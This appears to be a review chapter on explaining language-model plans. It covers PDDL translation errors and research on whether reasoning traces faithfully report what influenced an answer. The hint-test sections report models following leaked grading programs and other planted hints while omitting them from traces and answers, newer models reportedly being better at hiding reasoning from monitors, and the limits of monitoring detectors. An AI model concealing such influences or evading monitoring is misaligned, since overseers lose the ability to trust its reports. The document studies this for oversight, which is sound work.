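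Of the three designs, translation allows the most complete explanations. The system has a planning model, so it can compare plans, identify conflicting goals and correct a person's beliefs, as described in earlier sections. It can also give a faithful account of how the planner found the plan. But all of these explanations start from the PDDL, so a mistake in the translation carries over into them.

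### A valid, well-explained and wrong plan

Suppose the bridge is open and the dispatcher types, "Take the package to the hospital as cheaply as you can. It contains oxygen cylinders, and the city doesn't allow those on the bridge." The language model writes both PDDL files. It includes the starting fact that the package contains oxygen cylinders but fails to make driving over the bridge depend on it, so the fact has no effect.

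The planner finds the direct route, which costs 6, and the validator confirms that it works. The system tells the dispatcher that the truck will take the bridge because every other route costs at least 9. If she asks about the market route, it shows her a plan that costs 9. Each statement is true in the generated planning model, but the chosen plan breaks the city's rule, and the correct plan is the market route.

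| Check | Result | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the PDDL | The files are well formed | No |
| Run the planner | It finds a plan that costs 6 | No |
| Validate the plan against the generated PDDL | The plan works | No |
| Compare the plan with the market route | 6 is less than 9 | No |
| Compare the plan with the original request | Oxygen cylinders cross the bridge | Yes |
| Validate a plan that the request forbids | The plan works, although it should fail | Yes |
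| Show the dispatcher the conditions for using the bridge | The list doesn't mention oxygen | Yes, if she notices |

The second-to-last check comes from software testing. Before anyone relies on the PDDL, someone writes a short plan that the request forbids and another that it allows. Here the first would take the package over the bridge and the second would take it by the market. The validator should reject the first and accept the second. Whoever writes these test plans should work from the request alone, because a language model that has just misread the request may repeat the mistake in the tests.

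Model reconciliation could also reveal the error. The dispatcher believes that oxygen cylinders can't cross the bridge, but the system's planning model contains no such rule. To make its plan look right to her, the system would have to tell her that the rule doesn't exist. Since she has just typed the rule, she would probably realise that the system had misunderstood her. If the rule had come from a document she hadn't read, she might believe the system instead.

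Some translation errors are much easier to find than others. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the translation left out a road. The truck couldn't move, so the planner found no plan, and this failure made the missing road easy to find. A missing restriction can go unnoticed because it makes the problem easier to solve. A missing road can also go unnoticed if another route exists, because the planner then returns a less efficient plan instead of failing.

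Some planning models can't express a given restriction. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper about route planning, points out that using a language model to translate requests for a solver with a fixed set of constraints makes the solver easier to use but doesn't let it handle new kinds of problem. If the solver can't represent dangerous loads, the language model should tell the dispatcher and not quietly drop the rule.

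### How often translation goes wrong

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations pass the usual checks but misstate the task. They supplied the PDDL file that defines the actions and had language models write the file with the starting state and goal. Their system accepted a file if it parsed, used the given vocabulary correctly and led to a validated plan, and if a second language model judged that it matched the request.

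In one test with three simple domains, GPT-5.5 produced 59 files and the system accepted all of them, but four described a different problem from the one in the reference files. Opus 4.7 made no such errors in 60 files. So translation errors are now rare in simple domains, at least when the descriptions are as precise as in this test.

Problems with times and quantities are harder. The system accepted 59 of GPT-5.5's 60 files, but only four matched the reference exactly. The other 55 weren't necessarily wrong, because two different files can describe the same task. But some accepted files did contain errors. The system accepted one from GPT-4.1-mini for a request that a rover deliver a soil sample and "minimize the recharge counter". The PDDL set the counter to zero at the start but contained no instruction to minimise it, so the counter, like the fact about the oxygen cylinders, didn't influence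 the plan.

The language model that compared files with requests was not a reliable safeguard. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. This model was also GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models may do better.

Checking the plan against the request may work better than checking the PDDL against the request. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and repairs both PDDL files. A second language model is given the request and the plan but not the PDDL, so the PDDL can't mislead it. In one domain, a robot has to move rings between pegs, and the plans often moved a ring that was underneath another. The generated PDDL allowed this, but the second model could detect from the plan that the move was impossible.

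The system solved 90% of 106 problems with this check and 69% without it. The better of two methods in which the language model planned directly solved 75%. Most of the gain from the check came from the ring problems. On the Tower of Hanoi, a similar puzzle with discs, the system did slightly better without the check. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

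They also ran the final plans in a simulation of the real task, which the system never saw while writing the PDDL. Nine of the planner's 104 plans failed. A few of these failures may have come from converting the plans into the simulation's format, which sometimes went wrong even for correct plans. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which describes a system that writes PDDL after watching demonstrations of robot tasks, reports a similar but smaller gap. With GPT-5.5, that system found workable plans in 95% of cases and plans that matched the demonstration in 93.3%.

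Sometimes the request is ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues found that the answers in a trip-planning benchmark count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure, so the benchmark marked their plans wrong. Checking the PDDL could not show which meaning a traveller intended, so the system would have to ask her.

### Tasks without a formal model

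In most office and coding tasks, nobody has written down the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. Mangannavar and colleagues note that researchers usually judge language models that use software tools by user satisfaction, results on later tasks, or another language model's opinion. None of these methods can guarantee that a plan is valid, as a validator can.

A program can still check some parts of such a task exactly, such as whether a proposed meeting clashes with anyone's calendar or whether the items in a budget add up to the total. Kambhampati and colleagues also list simulators and unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs, as possible critics. They compare this to planning a NASA mission, where each specialist can at best say that a plan raises no objection from their point of view. An explanation based on such checks should name them, because saying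 only that "the plan passed its checks" could suggest that everything was checked.

Learned checkers are another option. *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph of steps and trains a neural network on good plans that the researchers have deliberately damaged. Its feedback helped language models correct their plans. But a checker trained this way estimates whether a plan resembles a good one, and may miss kinds of mistake that weren't in its training data.

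Suppose a language model plans a software update. It proposes to back up the customer database, convert the database to a new format and then install the new program. An engineer asks why it doesn't install the program first. She has no planning model from which to calculate an answer, but she can try both orders on a copy of the database. If the new program crashes when it reads the old format, the experiment gives her a contrastive explanation. That explanation covers only the two orders she tried and the data in the copy, and it doesn't show why the language model proposed this order.

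## Testing whether a language model admits what influenced its answer

Most current language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and an engineer who wonders why a model proposed one plan over another will look there. The trace reads like a process explanation. To test whether it is faithful, researchers add something to the question meant to influence the answer, check that it changed the answer, and see whether the trace mentions it.

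### Four criteria for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four criteria.

- **Causal relevance:** each step in the trace matters to the answer. If the model would give the same answer with a step replaced by its opposite, that step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the reasoning in the trace. A trace fails if the model settled on the answer for another reason and the trace only rationalises it.
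- **Completeness:** the trace includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic.

Suppose a model copies the market route from a sample plan, and its trace reads: "The bridge is closed. The truck is red. The market road is open, so it must be the cheapest route." The step about the truck's colour isn't causally relevant, because the colour makes no difference to the choice. The trace fails on causal dependence because the choice depended on the sample plan and not on this reasoning. It is incomplete because it omits the sample plan. The last step is unsound because an open road needn't be the cheapest.

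Barez and colleagues expect a trace to list only the factors that mattered and how they relate, not every computation in the model. They are less clear about soundness. They write that it isn't a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but they also call their four criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. An engineer looking for faults would do better without the soundness requirement, because a faithful trace should show any bad reasoning the model did.

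Many researchers already rely on traces being faithful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how they use it. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's reasoning. In most of these (18.6% of the total), the trace was part of the method, as when researchers read it to diagnose a model's errors. In the other 3.1%, a claim about safety or oversight depended on it. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). The exact figures depend on how one sorts the papers. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 24.4% overall and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

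### How the hint test works

Suppose a company wants to test a language model that chooses delivery routes. A tester writes 500 problems, each with four possible routes.

1. The model solves each problem without a hint, and the tester records its choice.
2. The tester picks one of the other three routes and asks again, adding a note that the head dispatcher thinks this route is the answer.
3. The tester compares the two answers. In 120 problems the model has switched to the hinted route. In 40 it has switched to one of the two remaining routes, and in 340 its answer hasn't changed.
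4. A person or a program reads the traces from the 120 switches to the hinted route, and finds that 40 of them give the dispatcher's opinion as a reason.

The other 380 problems don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected those answers. The raw rate is 40/120, or 33%.

This is slightly unfair to the model, because answers can also change by chance. The 40 switches to the two routes that nobody hinted at give an estimate of how often this happens, about 20 per route. About 20 of the 120 switches to the hinted route were therefore probably chance as well, and their traces had no influence to report. The corrected rate is 40/(120 − 20), or 40%. In general, it is

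m / (h − o/(k − 2)),

where k is the number of options, h the number of switches to the hinted option, o the number of switches to other options, and m the number of traces that mention the hint.

The correction assumes that chance switches fall evenly on all the options. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication of earlier hint tests run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that this assumption fails when the hint is right. Suppose a model retries 100 problems it got wrong, now with hints that name the correct route. It switches to the correct route in 50 and to other routes in 4, and 20 traces mention the hint. The formula subtracts 2 chance switches and gives 20/48, or 42%. But a model often gets a problem right when it tries again without a hint. If that accounts for 20 of the 50 switches, the hint caused only 30, and the rate is 20/30, or 67%.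 In Redwood Research's data, models that were asked again without a hint solved, at least once, about 41% of the questions they had first missed.

### From 25% to 90%

The first well-known result came from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers arranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* notes that the design is observational, since the researchers varied the questions but not the traces.

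Those models wrote step-by-step reasoning only when prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint and correcting for chance. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

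*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from two standard academic question sets, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint.

| Hint | What the model reads | Answers that moved to the hint | Traces that admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
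| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% |

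A sixth hint, which only reordered the options, changed few answers, and Young left it out of these rates. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, since two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young didn't subtract answers that switched by chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

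The order of the hints should worry anyone who wants to use traces to check plans. The two influences that traces most often left out resemble opinions from senior staff and plans from last week, which are common in a dispatch office, while stolen answer keys are rare there.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the two studies judged the traces differently.

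### The rate depends on the reader

The method used to judge faithfulness can greatly change the measured rate. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second ran the same search, then passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, and classified 82.6% of all the traces as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% as faithful.

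For the professor hint, the second classifier accepted 97.3% of traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. The second accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the second rejected. The two were applying different standards. A trace might note that a professor favours B, appear to work the problem out independently, and arrive at B. Such a trace mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason. If the model had chosen C before it saw the professor's opinion, the trace is probably misleading, so Sonnet's stricter standard seems closer to what an engineer needs. But Young compared the classifiers with one another and not with human judgments, so nobody knows how often Sonnet applied its standard correctly.

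Changing the classifier also changed the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet. Someone choosing a model by published rates should therefore compare only those from the same classifier.

Redwood Research found the same problem with DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from around the time of the original study, gave a faithfulness rate close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same traces as much more faithful. One disputed trace is about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin and understands that she will die. The trace argues at length for respecting her refusal. It also mentions that a leaked marking program expects option B, seeking a legal guardian, and includes the words "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that". It then goes back to arguing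 for respecting her refusal and ends there, but R1 answered B. Opus 4.8 judged the trace faithful because it cites the marking program when it switches to B, while Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because most of it argues against using the hint. Both verdicts are defensible, but a yes-or-no classifier can give only one.

### What the final answer leaves out

R1's final answer to that question defended the legal guardian with several paragraphs of medical ethics and law, and never mentioned the marking program. Such omissions are common. A second study from March 2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint. The table shows the results for 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

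| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the trace but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases. Models were most open about the professor hint, which they mentioned in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

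The size of the gap between trace and answer is uncertain. Young's search words included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply may have had no room for reasons. Still, 5,820 cases had a mention only in the trace and 48 had one only in the answer, and the search words and short answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Young suspects a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, since mentioning the hint might look bad in the answer but help the model in the trace.

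A dispatcher usually sees only the system's final message. If she asks why the system chose a route and its explanation draws only on that message, the explanation may omit an influence that an engineer could find in the logs.

### The newest models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each new model. Redwood Research quotes several cards in which Anthropic reported giving up on hint tests because its models had largely stopped using the hints. According to one card, Claude Opus 4 used them "in some settings essentially not at all". According to a later one, the change had "left us without a reliable metric".

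Redwood Research disputes this. It tested thirty models (ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight), and all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a user's opinion, but it followed an unexplained mark next to one of the options in 24% of cases, and it followed a leaked grading program more often than any other hint. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed. The newer GPT-5.6 models rarely did, and they followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the group.

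Comparisons between old and new models need care because many new ones show users only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a hint that the full trace mentions. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the post reports about 85% confidence in their basic conclusions.

In all thirty models, the traces were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and 19 after Redwood Research removed the questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a real planner are helpful, because sample plans and advice from experienced staff are usually right. Tests with wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore make traces look more complete than they would be in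 ordinary use.

The developers' most recent documents report related measures. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. It calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and gives no hint-test rate. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring.

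### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with inaccurate ones. A model computes along many paths at once, and a trace has to compress this into a single sequence of words, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be accurate but partial. They first reproduced the usual result. In small models from Meta and Google, at least 80% of the traces that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint.

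They then asked each hinted question 128 times. If n of the answers moved to the hint, and c of those traces mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B with k = 16, and less than 50% for the two other small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the omissions come from compression, because a model that never reported the hint wouldn't start doing so with more attempts.

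This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the measure can only rise as the number of attempts, k, increases. A model that mentions the hint in a random 10% of its traces reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models the curves for data tags and for marks next to the options stayed almost flat. But a model that mentions a hint in one trace in a thousand also produces an almost flat curve, reaching less than 2% after 16 attempts. Only 36% of the mentions reported by their automatic judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The measure also counts mentions across up to 16 traces, while a dispatcher reads only one.

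Their other evidence is stronger. Two tests that alter the trace or the model itself classified many of the same traces as faithful, including more than half for some models. This held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words. When the researchers removed the hint and gave the model traces that never mention it, those traces still pushed the model towards the hinted answer. So a trace can help produce an answer without mentioning what prompted it.

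Whether such a trace is good enough depends on its purpose. It would help an engineer who wants to know which considerations the model worked through, but would mislead a dispatcher who wants to know whether the model would have chosen this route without her manager's note. The trace is incomplete by the criteria of Barez and colleagues, because the hint was critical to the answer. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

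### Informative without being faithful

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead suggests treating the reasoning trace as a scratchpad. A model has little need to write down a hint that it can use without working through it. If it has to work through the hint in writing, those steps should be visible in the trace.

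To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, so that a model couldn't guess the answer. It kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, and added one of 131 clues to each. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to work out, such as an email saying that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. METR used a prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

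METR judged the traces by a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge using the clue, and a relaxed one, which requires only that the trace show every major step of working the clue out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw 8 × 2 in a dream and then adds 7, the trace fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. In 21,272 runs in which the models couldn't use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

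METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the tested model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly reported no clue use in 96.2% of those without. It detected about 99% even when the clues needed no written reasoning.

The detector achieved these impressive figures on an easier job than most overseers face. The problems were too hard for the model to solve without the clue, so a correct answer without a proper derivation showed that it had used the clue. A planner that copies a route from a sample plan could often have found the same route itself, and its trace may contain a sound comparison of routes. False alarms also matter when the behaviour is rare. If a model uses a forbidden clue in 100 of 10,000 runs, a detector with METR's rates would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 other runs,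 so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

The results may also be out of date. METR used models from 2025, and its findings held despite modest attempts to make those models hide their reasoning. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models are better at hiding their reasoning.

### Using the stated reason to make a prediction

Hint tests check only the influences a tester thinks to plant. A counterfactual test starts from the reason the model gives. If the model writes in its trace that it chose the market road because the bridge is closed, the tester can rerun the problem with the bridge open and see whether its choice changes.

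1. The tester identifies the factor that the trace presents as decisive.
2. She changes that factor in the question and leaves everything else as it was.
3. Someone who has read the trace predicts the new answer. With the bridge open, the truck should take the direct route.
4. The model answers the changed question, and the tester compares its answer with the prediction.

She should run both versions many times, as with the patient's test in the hospital requirement. Suppose the model chooses the market road in 19 of 20 runs with the bridge closed. If it chooses that road in only 1 of 20 runs with the bridge open, the stated reason predicts its behaviour well. If it still chooses that road in 18 of 20, the closure made almost no difference, and she should look for another influence, such as a sample plan.

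The test can fail an accurate trace. If the bridge is closed and the truck is also too heavy for it, opening the bridge does not change the route, even though the closure was a real reason. The tester would have to change both facts together. A trace can also pass without being a true process explanation, because a model might describe its usual behavior correctly without having reasoned as the trace shows. That description may be enough for a dispatcher who needs to know when the route will change.

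Researchers have also begun to use the test for training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the prompt for a second model contains the original question, the reasoning and the answer, from which it can predict how the first model will answer a changed question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, a paper from August, propose a more general approach. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between an explanation and the model's behaviour on another question. They would add a score φ for groups of related answers and train the model to maximise

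L + λ × (average of φ),

where L is the ordinary training score and λ sets how much consistency counts. For reasoning traces, φ is 0 if the trace explains how the model's answer differs between the original and the changed question, and −1 if it doesn't.

Training could improve this score in two ways. The model could learn to report that it copied the sample plan, which Pres and colleagues call self-description. Or it could learn to respond to the bridge, so that its original explanation becomes true, which they call self-alignment. For a planner, the second is usually better, because a dispatcher would rather have a route that accounts for the bridge than an admission that the route ignores it.

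Pres and colleagues warn that a model could also get a good consistency score without being useful, by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also acknowledge that strict consistency could make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility. One study they cite found that consistency training can increase sycophancy in models built to study such problems.

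Training on a test also makes that test less informative. A model that has learned to mention professors and leaked answer keys will do well on hint tests that use them, even if it doesn't admit when a manager's note influenced its answer. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about an earlier method that trained models to admit when they were exploiting flaws in their reward, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. A company that trains its planner this way should leave some kinds of influence out of the training and test only on those.

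## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A trace can mention every influence on an answer and still have had no effect on the answer. Suppose a language model writes a comparison of routes and then chooses the market road. It may have worked out the route by writing the comparison, or it may have chosen the route as soon as it read the problem and then written a comparison to match. The trace could be identical in both cases, so researchers can't tell which happened by reading it. Instead, they change the trace to see whether the answer changes, or they examine the model itself.

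### Editing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described the first four tests below. Later studies also remove single sentences from the trace. Suppose the trace reads: "The bridge is closed. The other roads are open. Going by the market costs 9. Nothing else is cheaper, so I'll take the market road."

1. **Cut it short.** The tester keeps only the first sentence or two and makes the model answer at once.
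2. **Insert a mistake.** She changes "closed" to "open", lets the model write the rest of the trace, and asks for the answer.
3. **Paraphrase it.** A second model, which hasn't seen the question, rewords the beginning, and the first model continues from there.
4. **Replace it with filler.** The model gets a row of dots as long as the trace.
5. **Remove a step.** The tester deletes one sentence and keeps the others.

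| Test | What a change suggests | What no change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The missing sentences mattered | The model could answer without them |
| Insert a mistake | The model used the altered sentence | It ignored the sentence, or noticed the mistake and corrected it |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording did something that its meaning doesn't explain | The meaning is probably what counts |
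| Replace it with filler | If dots work better than no trace, the model does useful work that its words don't show | Extra computing time alone doesn't help |
| Remove a step | The sentence mattered | It didn't matter, or other sentences supplied the same information |

In the first two tests, a changed answer suggests that the reasoning is faithful, while in the third it suggests the opposite. However, Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace can be faithful even if the model wrote it after settling on an answer, and can be unfaithful even if it affects the answer. They had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned, so each test can only rule out one kind of failure.

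To compare tasks, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one given after the full trace. Suppose it matches 40% of the time with no trace, 50% after one sentence, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. A line joining these points has an average height of 67.5%. The score is the area above the line, 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. A score of 0 would mean that the trace never changed the answer.

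The table shows the scores of a model with 175 billion parameters on five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing everyday passages | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
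| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra but less than 10% of the time in easy science, so the science traces mostly did not produce the answers. On the logic questions, the traces often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing made little difference on almost all of them. This suggests that the benefit came from the content of the traces rather than from extra computing time or information hidden in the wording. But accuracy on most tasks could have fallen by only a few points, so paraphrasing could not have had a large effect there.

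Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion. In a separate test with sums, the trace mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They suggest choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but for a planner that would mean giving up capability to get more informative traces.

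If a tester inserts a mistake into a trace and the model goes on to write "wait, the bridge is closed", the correction is visible, and an unchanged answer counts in the trace's favour. But some corrections are silent. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later, without comment, adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", which is the right figure. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer. A tester should therefore read how the trace continues as well as compare the answers.

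### The steps that seem to matter

People who read a trace usually look for the sentence that determined the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a related skill, recognising which earlier sentences a given sentence depends on. They took 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

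Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, choosing from four sentences for each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time. They did better with traces from R1 (38%) than from Qwen (21%).

One of the problems asks how far James sprints in a week. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the sentence that repeats the figures from the problem. Few people would guess that. The example also shows a weakness of the study. Levy and colleagues measured what changed the next sentence, which need not be what changed the answer. Without the remark about breaking things down, the model wrote something else next, but it might have mentioned the 60 metres one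 sentence later and reached the same total.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer directly. The readers in their study were language models, not people. They stopped each trace before and after every step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and calculated the step's advantage:

advantage = (share that reach the original answer with the step) − (share that reach it without the step).

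In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake in its own work, in almost the same words. The first remark changed nothing. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and the share rose from 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the share by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of the steps in their main test were consequential. Almost all traces for hard competition problems contained at least one such step, but fewer traces for easier problems did.

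Language models given only the text were poor at finding these steps. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in those traces, compared with 8–16% in traces that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suspect that traces with wrong answers are easier because the model often changes course at the step where it states the wrong answer, and that step is easy to spot.

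The plans that reach a dispatcher have usually passed a validator, so their traces are more like the ones that ended in right answers, where the decisive step was hardest to find. An engineer who wants to know which sentence led to the choice of the market road would have to rerun the model from several points in the trace.

A step with no advantage may still be necessary, because low advantage means only that the step was predictable. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. If the model would always work out a certain part of it at that point, writing that part down doesn't change the odds of success, but a model that got it wrong might fail.

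The same measure helps interpret the hint tests in the previous section. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a hint. Adding the hint reduced the share of traces with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the hint might have contributed nothing to the answer.

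### Changing or reading the model itself

When a tester deletes information from a model's trace, the model can sometimes restore it from memory. Unlearning tests avoid this by changing the model. Suppose the trace includes "trucks of this type are too heavy for the old bridge", which the model learned in training. The tester briefly trains the model until it no longer produces this fact, checks that its other abilities are intact, and asks for a route again. If the route changes, the model was relying on that knowledge. The test doesn't work for facts given in the question, such as today's closures, and the training may also damage related knowledge.

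Researchers measure contextual faithfulness by editing text and parametric faithfulness by editing the model's parameters. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a developer who trains for one should test the other too. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) proposes a framework for checking how reliable such measures are and argues that no single measure is sufficient for every task.

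Other methods leave the model as it is and read its internal activity, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activity partway through a trace. They compared the probes with the cut-short test and with a second language model that read the text so far and judged whether the model being tested had settled on an answer.

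On general exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could identify the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch by subtracting the rate at which the second model's accuracy rises from the rate at which the probe's does, so 0 means that the answer emerges in the text as fast as it does inside the model. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

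In one trace, R1 had to define "New World Order". The probe's confidence in its answer was over 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another trace, about Python, R1 first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version. It then noted the version difference in its written reasoning, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

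Remarks such as "wait" were at least partly genuine, since they appeared 45 times per 1,000 steps in traces where the probe was less confident, compared with 20 where it was more confident. But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before those changes.

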